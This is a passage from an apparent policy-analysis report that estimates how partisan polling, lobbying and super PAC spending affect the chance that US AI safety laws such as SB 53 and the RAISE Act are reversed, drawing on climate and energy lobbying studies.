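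So far, party leaders have sent mixed cues on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes Trump attacking AI "doomers" online in September 2026 while other Republicans took more nuanced positions. Democrats called the issue urgent but had no common plan. *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters that week, found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI. Another 42 percent were unsure, and a clearer cue could still sway them.

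### Support for rules

More Republicans than Democrats supported regulating AI in a February 2026 Vanderbilt University poll, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes a poll from the same weeks in which Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

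The wording probably explains much of the difference. Someone who says the government has done too little is criticizing the government as well as asking for rules. Trump led the government in early 2026, so Democrats had a reason unrelated to AI to choose that answer.

Other pollsters asked about priorities or particular rules. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports on whether voters would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* gives results on reviewing advanced models before release, from the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most recent question about regulation. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*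 (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, has the oldest figures below.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland | July 30–August 7, 2025; 1,202 adults | AI that makes important decisions about people should pass a government test before use | 81% | 84% | −3 |
| Vanderbilt | February 20–23, 2026; 1,032 adults | Favor regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 |
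| Annenberg | February 17–March 20, 2026; 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| Fox News | May 15–18, 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | +6 |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Support a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% | +12 |
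| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Prioritize safety over innovation | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| Navigator Research | October 2026; national survey | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | +13 |

A poll of 1,000 people includes perhaps 400 supporters of each party, few enough that chance alone can move the gap between them by about 7 points in either direction. The true gap could therefore easily be zero in four of these seven cases. The majority support is much more certain, since more than half of Republicans chose the pro-regulation answer in every poll, even the one with the least favorable wording.

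The table's figures can't be read as a trend. The gap is −5 in February and +13 in October, but those figures come from Vanderbilt and Navigator respectively, which asked different questions. If the February figure had come from Annenberg, the gap would appear to have halved.

The Maryland poll offers some evidence of what a campaign against a rule could achieve, because respondents read arguments from both sides before answering. Majorities of 59 to 69 percent found the arguments against government testing and audits convincing, including the warning that caution would hurt innovation, but larger majorities found the arguments in favor convincing, and the parties ended up almost equally supportive. In a real campaign, however, party leaders would make the arguments, and Cohen's experiment suggests that who makes an argument could influence people more than its content. The sample also came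 from volunteer online panels, with a response rate of 7.9 percent.

The partisan gap depends on the rule as well as the wording. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reports a gap of only 5 points on another AI Policy Institute question, about whether the industry needs guardrails. Balara reports that six in ten Democrats said the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. A funder estimating a policy's value should therefore expect a treaty to split the parties more than a domestic testing rule would.

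Competition with China is the argument most likely to divide the parties further. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call that competition highly important, although most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. If opponents can persuade Republicans that a safety law would make the country lose that lead, the partisan gap on the law could come to resemble the one on coordination.

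### What repeated questions show

Polls can show whether a partisan gap is changing only if they repeat the same question in the same way. Pew Research Center has repeated three useful questions. The concern figures below come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), except for the 2021 gap, which comes from Tech Brew (2025). The confidence figures come from Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 adults.

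| Answer | Earlier gap | Latest gap |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | about −15 (2021), −13 (2023) | +1 (June 2025) |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | −16 (2024) | +13 (February 2026) |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | −1 (2024) | +12 (February 2026) |

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Between 2023 and 2025, Republicans' concern fell by 9 points while Democrats' rose by 5, which closed the gap. Falling concern among Republicans is a bad sign for any rule that needs their support, but someone watching only for a wide gap would have taken the change as good news.

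Democrats may have become more worried about AI than Republicans since then. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults in which 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans agreed that AI was developing too quickly. Navigator Research found Democrats 12 points more likely to be more anxious than hopeful. But neither poll used the question from Pew's series. Pew asked that question again in June 2026, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52 percent of all adults were more concerned than excited, up from 50 percent a year earlier, but breaks the result down only by age, not by party.

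Confidence in government changed most, by 29 points in two years, most likely because a Republican replaced a Democrat as president. Anderson and Bishop report a similar pattern from a differently worded question in March 2025, when 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats trusted the European Union more than the United States. A gap that follows the presidency this closely could reverse again after the next election, so an estimator should not treat it as a lasting split over safety rules. The gap may still affect preemption, since Democrats who distrust the federal government have more reason to defend state laws.

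The partisan gap in opinion of AI companies is new. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known companies, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios 2026). Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its technology, had a gap of only 1 point and ranked 15th, compared with 68th for OpenAI.

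The Harris scores call for some caution because, according to Axios, only about 325 people rate each company, which leaves a small number in each party, and Harris changed its scoring formula in 2026. The change moved the average company's score by only 0.1 points, but it could have affected one party's scores more than the other's. Pew, which did not use the Harris formula, surveyed people during the same weeks and found a shift of similar size in confidence in AI companies generally, so the new formula is unlikely to have produced the whole gap.

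Republicans' warmer view of AI companies could make Republican officials more receptive to the industry's lobbyists. But Republican voters who like OpenAI could still support rules such as government testing of its models, just as many drivers like their cars and want crash tests.

Published comparisons of support for rules over time mostly cover the public as a whole. In the Maryland surveys, support for government testing went from 81 percent in 2024 to 79 percent in 2025. Navigator Research found that the share wanting more regulation rose from 60 to 66 percent between December 2025 and October 2026, and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes an increase from 61 to 64 percent between March and September 2026. Total support has held steady or grown, but these figures can't show whether the gap between the parties widened.

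### Which party voters trust on AI

A rule is most vulnerable when voters see the whole issue as belonging to one party. Results on AI differed across three national polls in September 2026. The New York Times and Siena found that voters trusted Republicans more, by 42 to 40 percent, according to Rothschild, while the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42 to 29. In the poll that Labow describes, 23 percent trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

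When answers depend this heavily on the pollster, most voters probably don't have a firm view. According to Ortutay and Sanders, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the losing Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with about 75 points on immigration and the economy. Voters can evidently agree fairly well on whether there should be AI rules while dividing sharply over who should make them. If campaigns turn the choice of rules into a choice between leaders, the 65-point gap could become the relevant one.

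### Climate change as a test

Climate change is a useful test of the indicator because the partisan gap on it opened within living memory. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters believed that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats believed this, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright (2008) showed this split in *A Widening Gap*, using questions that Gallup had asked repeatedly.

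Organized opposition to climate policy came well before the partisan gap in polls, so the gap would have come too late to serve as a warning of it. Companies and trade groups formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to fight limits on emissions, and in July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. The gap did come before the defeat of the most ambitious national bill, a limit on emissions that passed the House in 2009 with only eight Republican votes and never came to a vote in the Senate.

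The AI industry has also organized before voters split. Leading the Future launched two months after Pew found Republicans and Democrats almost equally concerned about AI. In both cases, the partisan gap gave no early warning of opposition spending. It may be a better warning that opponents could soon win votes along party lines, though one case is weak evidence for that.

The cause of the climate gap matters to anyone estimating the value of a policy win. Many writers blame conservative think tanks and fossil fuel companies for turning Republicans against climate science. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Democratic politicians, who featured prominently in news coverage of climate change, also drove Republican voters away. If the same happens with AI, a win that makes a Democratic governor or candidate the public face of safety could widen the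 gap even if opponents spend nothing, and an estimator would count that damage in q.

### Whether policy wins turn opinion against the cause

A win could also provoke ordinary voters directly. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Benjamin Bishin, Thomas Hayes, Matthew Incantalupo and Charles Anthony Smith (2016) looked for this effect in gay rights, where many commentators had warned of backlash. In online experiments, they randomly assigned people to read about gains in gay rights or about something else, and compared their attitudes. They also ran a natural experiment, comparing opinion before and after the Supreme Court's 2013 rulings on same-sex marriage.

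They found no backlash among the public as a whole or among groups already inclined to dislike gay people. In a later book, *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021), the same four researchers argue that organized leaders produce much of what looks like a popular backlash. Iowa may be an example. In 2010, a year after the state's supreme court legalized same-sex marriage, national groups paid for a campaign that persuaded voters to remove three of its justices. Opponents can punish officials for a decision without changing many people's minds about it.

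In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, Leah Stokes (2016) found that voters in Ontario punished the province's Liberal government over wind turbines. The government had passed a law in 2009 to promote renewable energy and taken most control over siting away from local communities. Because developers chose sites partly for their wind, Stokes could compare voting in places that received turbines with voting in otherwise similar places that didn't.

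The Liberals lost between 4 and 10 percent of the vote near the turbines, and the effect reached about three kilometers. Voters punished the provincial Liberals, who were responsible for the policy, but not the federal Liberals. The policy remained popular in the province as a whole, but the people who had to live near the turbines cared enough to change their votes. A Progressive Conservative government repealed the law after winning the 2018 election, although Stokes's study ended too early to show how much the turbines contributed to the party's victory.

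The two findings are compatible if voters react mainly to burdens they can see. Reading about someone else's right to marry placed no burden on the participants, while people near a turbine had to live with it. Laws like SB 53 put their direct costs on a few large developers, so they are closer to the gay-rights case, and an estimator has little reason to expect ordinary voters to revolt. Support for regulation rose during 2026, after California and New York had enacted their laws, which is consistent with this, though few of the people polled would have known about either law. A rule that made a popular chatbot slower or more expensive would be closer to the turbine case, because users would notice the change.

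### How far a change in the gap should move an estimate

An estimator should adjust the reversal rate only if the partisan gap on a repeated question about support for rules changes by more than chance would explain. With about 400 supporters of each party in each poll, the gap has to move by nearly 10 points between two polls. In samples as large as Pew's, 4 or 5 points is enough. Another poll that confirmed the change would be more informative than a finer calculation from the poll that first showed it.

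Support in the less favorable party matters more than the gap between the parties. In Navigator Research's October poll, 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation. If Democratic support rose to 90 percent, the gap would widen from 13 to 29 points, but Republican officials would have no new reason to repeal anything. If Republican support fell to 45 percent, the gap would also be 29 points, but repeal would no longer put those officials at odds with most of their own voters.

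Even a clear change in the polls should change the estimate only modestly, because voters can split by party without officials doing the same, and vice versa. In the example at the start, a full split between the parties added 4 percentage points to the annual reversal rate. Suppose a fall in Republican support raises the estimator's probability of such a split from 20 to 30 percent. The expected reversal rate then rises by 0.4 points, which reduces the law's value by about $3 million, or 2 percent. The 2026 polls don't justify even that adjustment, because no question asked repeatedly shows Republican support for rules falling.

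Polls are poor predictors of officials' positions, partly because most voters have other priorities. The share who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, but only to 21 percent, compared with 61 percent for inflation and the cost of living. A Republican legislator can vote against rules that most Republican voters want and expect few of them to notice, but donors and party leaders will notice and may want something different. The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws in a year when every poll in the table found that most Republicans favored regulation or safety.

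Officials can also be more united than their voters. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and Republicans and Democrats have sponsored AI bills together since. An estimator should therefore give sponsorship and roll-call votes more weight than polls when setting the reversal rate. If Republicans stopped sponsoring safety bills, the estimator should raise the rate, even if Republican voters still supported the rules in polls.

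## From opposition spending to a chance of reversal

Parties and voters set much of a law's exposure to reversal, but the backlash term also needs a figure for what the opponents' money adds. An estimator can start with the induced spending, x, and the amount that allies spend in reply, y. Multiplying each by its effectiveness and subtracting gives:

change in the chance of reversal = r·x − s·y

Opponents gain r percentage points from each $100 million they spend, and allies take back s points with the same sum. If r and s are equal, only the difference between the two sides' spending matters. Each Congress lasts two years, so an increase of 2 points over one Congress adds about 1 point to the yearly reversal rate, and this added point is Δh. The allies' spending lowers Δh, but its cost still belongs in B.

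Nobody has measured r for AI laws. The closest evidence comes from lobbying on energy and climate bills and from experiments with campaign advertising.

### Lobbying on energy and climate bills

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) tracks every energy policy that members of Congress introduced in 2007 and 2008, except those in spending bills. Kang followed policies instead of bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar power failed in an energy bill and then became law as part of the bank bailout. Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies.

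Companies disclose how much they spend on lobbying in total but not on each policy, so Kang inferred the amounts from a model. In the model, four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) each decide whether to lobby on a policy. A coalition that lobbies keeps spending until another dollar would bring it only a dollar of expected benefit.

Lobbying had a tiny estimated effect. It changed a policy's chance of enactment by 0.054 percentage points on average, and by about 0.4 points at most. When both sides lobbied, about 20 percent of their effects canceled out. Even if no one lobbied for a policy that was otherwise certain to pass, a coalition spending $3 million against it would lower its chance by only an estimated 1.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

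Each additional dollar also achieves less. On Kang's fitted curve, doubling a coalition's spending increases its effect by about 22 percent. Extending the curve to $100 million, far beyond anything in the data, gives a reduction of at most 3.2 points.

The Waxman–Markey climate bill, which passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate, attracted much more money. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on it, roughly 14 percent of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) estimated how that spending affected the bill's chances.

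The researchers first had to work out which companies stood to gain or lose from the bill. During the debate, people could bet on whether it would pass, and the price of the bet gave a running estimate of its chances. If a company's shares tended to fall when those chances rose, investors expected the bill to hurt it. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, notes that this method did not rely on what companies said about their interests. The expected losers included Boeing, Ford and Walmart, and the expected winners included General Electric.

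Meng and Rode then compared each company's expected gain or loss with its lobbying and used a model of competitive lobbying to interpret the pattern. They concluded that the companies that stood to lose had lobbied more effectively. Lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 percent to 42 percent, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago. An earlier estimate had put the climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion, so the 13-point drop represents about $60 billion in expected damage.

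The 13-point estimate depends on the model, since nobody could observe the bill's chances without lobbying. It is also hard to reconcile with Kang's results. If a single coalition had spent half of the $700 million against the bill, Kang's curve would imply that the bill's chances fell by about 2.5 points from 55 percent. Part of the explanation may be that over 70 percent of Kang's policies never got out of committee, and money can do little to change the chances of a proposal that is very unlikely to pass. Waxman–Markey was close to passing, and a few senators could decide the outcome.

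### Why money can look powerless

The broadest study of lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008 manuscript of a 2009 book), found almost no connection between resources and results. To include ordinary issues, not just famous ones, the researchers chose organizations from federal lobbying reports and asked a lobbyist at each to name the issue he or she had worked on most recently. They followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years.

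*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier version of the book's chapter on money, compared the groups' budgets, lobbying expenses, campaign contributions and other resources with whether they got what they wanted. None of the correlations reached 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match. The richer side of an issue won about half the time, between 45 and 56 percent depending on the measure of resources.

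A group might still have lost something if it had stopped spending. Leech and colleagues point out that groups commit more resources when their rivals do and when they see a real chance of winning or losing. In 2000, when Congress debated permanent normal trade relations with China, each side had powerful government allies and the backing of large organizations. When such efforts cancel out, money seems to have had no effect, even though either side might have lost badly by spending nothing.

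Coalitions of rich and poor groups also hide the effect of resources. Every member of a coalition gets the same result, so a poor consumer group counts as a winner whenever its rich partners win. Telephone companies, for example, paid for the whole campaign to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone bills and recruited dozens of citizen groups to join it. Leech and colleagues found only weak correlations, from 0.05 to 0.30, between a group's resources and those of its allies.

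The phone-tax campaign failed even though it had money, public support and no organized opponents. The House passed the campaign's bill in May 2000 with two votes against, but the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time. By the next session, the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut was gone.

As the phone companies discovered, changing a law is harder than keeping it. Baumgartner and colleagues call defending existing policy one of the best single predictors of success. A new proposal has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, while its opponents need to stop it only once. In Kang's main model, spending $3 million in support of a policy raises its chance of enactment by at most 0.05 points, a small fraction of the effect the same sum can have in opposition. But that difference disappeared when Kang used another formula for how spending affects enactment.

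Failed proposals also seldom become law soon afterward. Of the 493 energy policies that Congress did not enact in 2007 and 2008, members reintroduced 170 over the next four years. Only two of those became law, both in response to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

This advantage helps the AI industry while a safety bill is pending and helps advocates once the bill becomes law. Companies that want to remove the RAISE Act need New York's legislature or Congress to pass a new law. The history of energy bills gives some reason to doubt that repeated proposals alone will lead Congress to override state AI laws. The advantage protects less against executive orders and funding conditions, which do not need a vote.

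Lobbyists may also succeed by keeping an issue off the agenda, and none of these studies would detect that. Kang took the list of introduced policies as given and warned that the presence alone of well-equipped interest groups may deter some proposals. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues argue that businesses get their way when nobody opposes them or when their opponents can't fight every battle. Safety advocates who can defend a law in California may have no lobbyist in a smaller state.

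This may help explain a disagreement between Baumgartner's team and Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, described in the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). Gilens and Page found that federal policy followed the preferences of wealthy people and business groups much more closely than those of average citizens. Businesses could strongly influence policy overall while winning only about half the fights in which someone organizes against them.

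### If money buys policy, why is there so little of it?

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder took up the old question of why companies don't give far more to campaigns if contributions can buy policy. Campaigns for federal office in 2000 cost about $3 billion, while the federal government spent nearly $2 trillion a year. The three reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress, in which about three-quarters of the estimates showed no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They concluded that most donors are individuals who give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as they might give to a charity.

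One reply is that campaign contributions are a small part of political spending. Leech and colleagues put lobbying of the federal government at about $2 billion a year and interest groups' contributions at about $500 million per two-year election cycle, so lobbying spending is about eight times as large over the same period. Another reply is that a group may be able to influence a candidate by threatening to fund the candidate's opponent, as Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan have argued. In that case, much of the money that gives the group influence is never spent.

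Kang's results suggest a third explanation, which is that companies did not spend more on lobbying because each extra dollar achieved less than the one before. The average policy was worth more than $500 million to an energy coalition, so raising its chance of enactment by a tenth of a percentage point was worth more than $500,000. Kang estimated average returns on lobbying of 137 to 152 percent. A company may also hold back in the hope that others in its industry will pay.

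Ansolabehere and his coauthors' answer fits Leading the Future poorly. Its main donors gave $25 million at a time and have large investments in AI, and there are too few of them for any one to leave the cost to the rest. Kang's explanation fits better. If overriding state laws were worth $10 billion to the industry, a $50 million campaign would pay for itself by raising the chance of an override by half a percentage point. Estimators therefore can't infer from the opponents' willingness to spend $50 million that the money will change much.

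### What campaign money does to votes

A super PAC can affect a law only by changing who wins office or what officeholders do. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones to estimate how campaign contact affects voters' choice of candidate. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters by mail, phone or a visit, and researchers compare their choices with those of similar voters the campaign didn't contact.

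| Type of election | Average effect on vote choice | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| General, contact within two months of the vote | 0.13 points | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| Primary | 4.51 points | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 points | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The general-election average amounts to about one extra vote for every 800 people contacted. Contact earlier in the campaign seemed to work when researchers measured the effect immediately, but it had faded in the few studies that checked again later. Competition between campaigns can't explain the result, because an opponent would not have known which voters were in the treated group and so could not have aimed its reply at them.

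Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters in a general election follow the party label, and by election day they have already heard whatever else they want to know. In a primary, the candidates share a label, so an advertisement or a conversation can make more difference. But the evidence from primaries is thin. There are only seven estimates, ranging from 0.4 points for recorded phone calls to 42 points for candidate visits, and the interval for the average includes zero.

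Only two of the estimates from the last two months of general elections are for television advertising, on which super PACs spend heavily. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied broadcast advertising in races from 2000 to 2018, from president down to state treasurer. They compared how results changed in places where the balance of advertising changed by different amounts. They also compared neighboring counties in different television markets, which receive different advertisements. Advertising affected results at every level, but much more in races for lower offices than in presidential races. Voters know less about a candidate for attorney general than about a presidential nominee, so an advertisement is more likely to tell them something new.

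*Online Appendix to Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising* (Bird and Peress, 2025) gives figures for the 2000 presidential primaries. It measures advertising in rating points, where 1,000 points means that the average viewer could see an advertisement ten times. If nobody had been advertising, 1,000 points of positive advertising would have added about 1.5 percentage points to the vote share of a leading candidate such as Al Gore or George W. Bush, but only about 0.3 for Steve Forbes, who started at 4 percent. Attack advertisements by Gore or his rival Bill Bradley would have added about 2.5 percentage points to the attacker's share. A super PAC that enters a race already full of advertisements should expect a smaller gain.

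By this evidence, the AI networks chose well when they put most of their money into House primaries, but winning a primary doesn't change a law. Suppose $40 million gives the industry two extra friendly House members. Suppose also that the House has a 50 percent chance of voting on preemption, and that the number of votes in favor is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 100-vote range around a majority. Each extra member then has a 0.5 percent chance of changing the result, so the two together add 1 percentage point to the chance of passage in the House. The Senate, which rejected the 2025 moratorium almost unanimously, would still have to agree.

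### The races of November 2026

Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, was Leading the Future's largest bet in a competitive race that autumn. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan reports that, in Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network also lost. The same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

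These results give little information about the effect of the spending. Suppose two committees each support ten candidates. The first picks safe seats and wins all ten, but its spending changes nothing. The second picks long shots and raises each one's chance of winning from 20 to 40 percent. It can expect to lose six races, but also to add two members who would not otherwise have won. Judging the committees by their win rates would favor the first, even though it wasted its money.

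Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so many of its victories would have happened anyway. Its defeats are just as hard to interpret. Republicans supported by Public First mostly lost close races too, which suggests that voters reacted more to the party than to who paid for the ads. Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million, or by less if Andrews had not been able to use it against her. The AI committees' $79 million was also only about 2 percent of the more than $4 billion that The Intercept reports for advertising in House and Senate races.

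An estimator could learn more by comparing each election result with a forecast made before the spending began. But the networks chose their races, so the candidates they supported may have differed from others in ways the forecast didn't account for.

The winners' promises may matter more than which candidates won. Matt Sledge of The Intercept observed that candidates in the general election competed to appear more committed to AI safety than their opponents. If the spending encouraged this, it lowered the risk of reversal even in races where the industry's candidate won.

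### A conversion from Waxman–Markey

We can estimate r roughly from Meng and Rode's figures by dividing the 13 points by $700 million, which gives about 1.9 points per $100 million. But the $700 million includes money from the bill's supporters as well as its opponents, so 1.9 is not the effect of opposition money.

EPIC reports that the expected winners outspent the losers, while Gabbatiss describes the sums as comparable. If each side spent $350 million, the opponents' money canceled whatever the supporters' money added and also removed the 13 points. Per $100 million, the opponents therefore moved 13/3.5, or 3.7, more points than the supporters. If the supporters achieved nothing, r is 3.7 and s is zero. If they were half as effective as the opponents, r is 7.4 and s is 3.7. The example below uses the second pair, although the split is a guess.

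Suppose a safety law provokes $20 million of opposition in every Congress for ten years. That is close to the $18.7 million per bill in the earlier illustration, which assumed that three bills provoked 40 percent of Leading the Future's money. As in the running example, the law is worth $20 million a year and would face a 3 percent annual reversal rate without the opposition.

| Allies' reply in each Congress | Added chance of reversal per Congress | Δh per year | Loss in the law's value |
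|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 points | 0.74 points | $6.0 million |
| $10 million | 1.1 points | 0.56 points | $4.5 million |
| $20 million | 0.7 points | 0.37 points | $3.0 million |

If the donors spend the $20 million only once, in the first two years, and allies don't respond, the loss falls from $6.0 million to about $2.3 million. The allies' defense costs $10 million in each of five Congresses but saves only $1.5 million of this law's value, so it would be justified only if it also protected many other rules.

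The running example assumed that opposition adds 5 points a year to the reversal rate. At the Waxman–Markey rate of 7.4 points per $100 million, and if allies spent nothing in response, one law would have to provoke about $135 million of opposition spending in every Congress to add that much. Leading the Future had announced only slightly more, about $140 million, by April 2026, and no single law provoked all of its fundraising. If the Waxman–Markey rate is even roughly right, 5 points is too high for an ordinary safety law.

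The figures in the table may still be too high, because lobbying moves a close contest more easily than a lopsided one. Waxman–Markey began with a 55 percent chance of passing, but a law with a 3 percent annual reversal rate has only a 5.8 percent chance of reversal in one Congress. An estimator can allow for this by assuming that money multiplies the odds of reversal by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of points to the probability. If allies don't respond, the $20 million then raises the chance of reversal from 5.8 to about 6.2 percent. Δh is about 0.18 points, and the loss is about $1.5 million instead of $6.0 million.

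The 3.7 and 7.4 are also averages over hundreds of millions of dollars. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a summary from Meng's research group, notes that spending had diminishing returns on both sides. The first $20 million in a new fight would therefore achieve more than the average rate, and $20 million added to a large existing campaign would achieve less.

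### The contest function

Economists often describe such fights with a formula that builds in both diminishing returns and the rival's spending. In its simplest form, usually credited to Gordon Tullock, the chance that opponents win is:

p = x^m/(x^m + y^m)

Here x and y are the two sides' total spending on the fight, not just the induced part, and m measures how decisive money is. If m is zero, spending makes no difference and each side wins half the time. If m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If m is above 1, the side that spends more has a chance of winning greater than its share.

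In this form, a side that spends anything against a rival that spends nothing is certain to win, and the phone-tax campaign is enough to show that this is wrong. The formula also gives equal spenders equal chances, although existing laws usually survive. Kang's version avoids both problems by including the chance a policy would have without lobbying. A simpler correction is to multiply the odds by a constant, k:

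p/(1 − p) = k·(x/y)^m

Setting k at 0.062 gives opponents a 5.8 percent chance of reversing the law per Congress when both sides spend equally, which matches the 3 percent annual rate. Suppose each side already spends $50 million per Congress and the law provokes opponents to spend another $20 million.

| m | Chance of winning with twice the rival's money, in an even contest | Δh if allies do not reply | Δh if allies add $10 million |
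|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 55% | 0.30 points | 0.13 points |
| 1 | 67% | 1.15 points | 0.48 points |
| 2 | 80% | 2.72 points | 1.04 points |

If allies do not respond, Δh is about nine times as large at the highest m as at the lowest. If allies add the full $20 million, the ratio of spending does not change, so Δh is zero for every m. The only loss from the provoked spending in this fight is then the allies' cost in B.

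The 0.29 in the table is Kang's estimate of the corresponding exponent. The 98 issues also suggest a low m. If the richer side typically had twice the poorer side's resources, winning 45 to 56 percent of the time would imply an m between about −0.3 and 0.35. Both estimates could be too low, because groups that fear losing spend more, which makes money look less useful than it is. Still, the lobbying evidence doesn't support an m of 2.

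The effect also depends on how much each side is already spending. If each side had started with $10 million instead of $50 million, the extra $20 million would have tripled the opponents' budget. With m at 1 and no reply, Δh would be 5.5 points instead of 1.15. The same induced spending is therefore more dangerous in a state capital where little is being spent than in Washington, where both sides are already well funded.

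### What may not carry over to AI

Opponents of Waxman–Markey tried to stop a new law, while opponents of the RAISE Act or SB 53 would be trying to undo an existing one. In a fight over preemption, AI companies would be supporting a new bill and safety advocates would be opposing it. If effectiveness depends on which side wants change, the industry's spending should have the effect measured for Waxman–Markey's supporters, 3.7 points per $100 million, and the advocates' spending the effect measured for its opponents, 7.4 points. Then $10 million from allies would cancel $20 million from the industry. The Waxman–Markey figures for opponents would be a better guide to q, since blocking a later safety bill is similar to blocking a climate bill.

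But the losing companies may have been more effective for other reasons. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that those companies might have been better at organizing, gathering information about the bill's consequences, or lobbying on related issues, and that their data could not show which explanation was right. AI companies could keep any of these advantages when they try to repeal a law that already regulates them.

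The kind of money differs too. Meng and Rode measured lobbying, as did Kang, while most of the money in the estimate of induced AI spending went to super PACs. A lobbyist can ask for a particular clause, but a super PAC has to influence an election and then hope that the winner helps. For that reason alone, $20 million of super PAC money probably affects a specific law less than $20 million of lobbying. The exception would be money that frightens legislators it doesn't target.

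Preemption might also pass without a public fight like the one over Waxman–Markey. Congress could put a clause overriding state laws in a large, unrelated bill, as it did with the solar tax credit, and few members would vote against the whole bill to stop the clause. An estimate based only on votes on separate preemption bills would understate that risk.

The lobbying studies cover only Congress, but the laws most worth protecting are in the states. Some states also let voters overturn or rewrite a law directly, and Kalla and Broockman found the clearest effect of campaigning in ballot measures. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a California measure exempting them from a 2019 law that would have made many of their drivers employees. Their opponents spent roughly a tenth as much, and the measure passed with almost 59 percent of the vote. A similar campaign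 against an AI safety law would start from a worse position, because polls show that voters in both parties favor regulating AI.

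## How often enacted rules are repealed

The running example has so far assumed that a law faces a 3 percent chance of reversal each year without induced opposition. Researchers have followed hundreds of laws after enactment, and their results imply yearly rates from about 0.2 to 7 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted as the end of a law.

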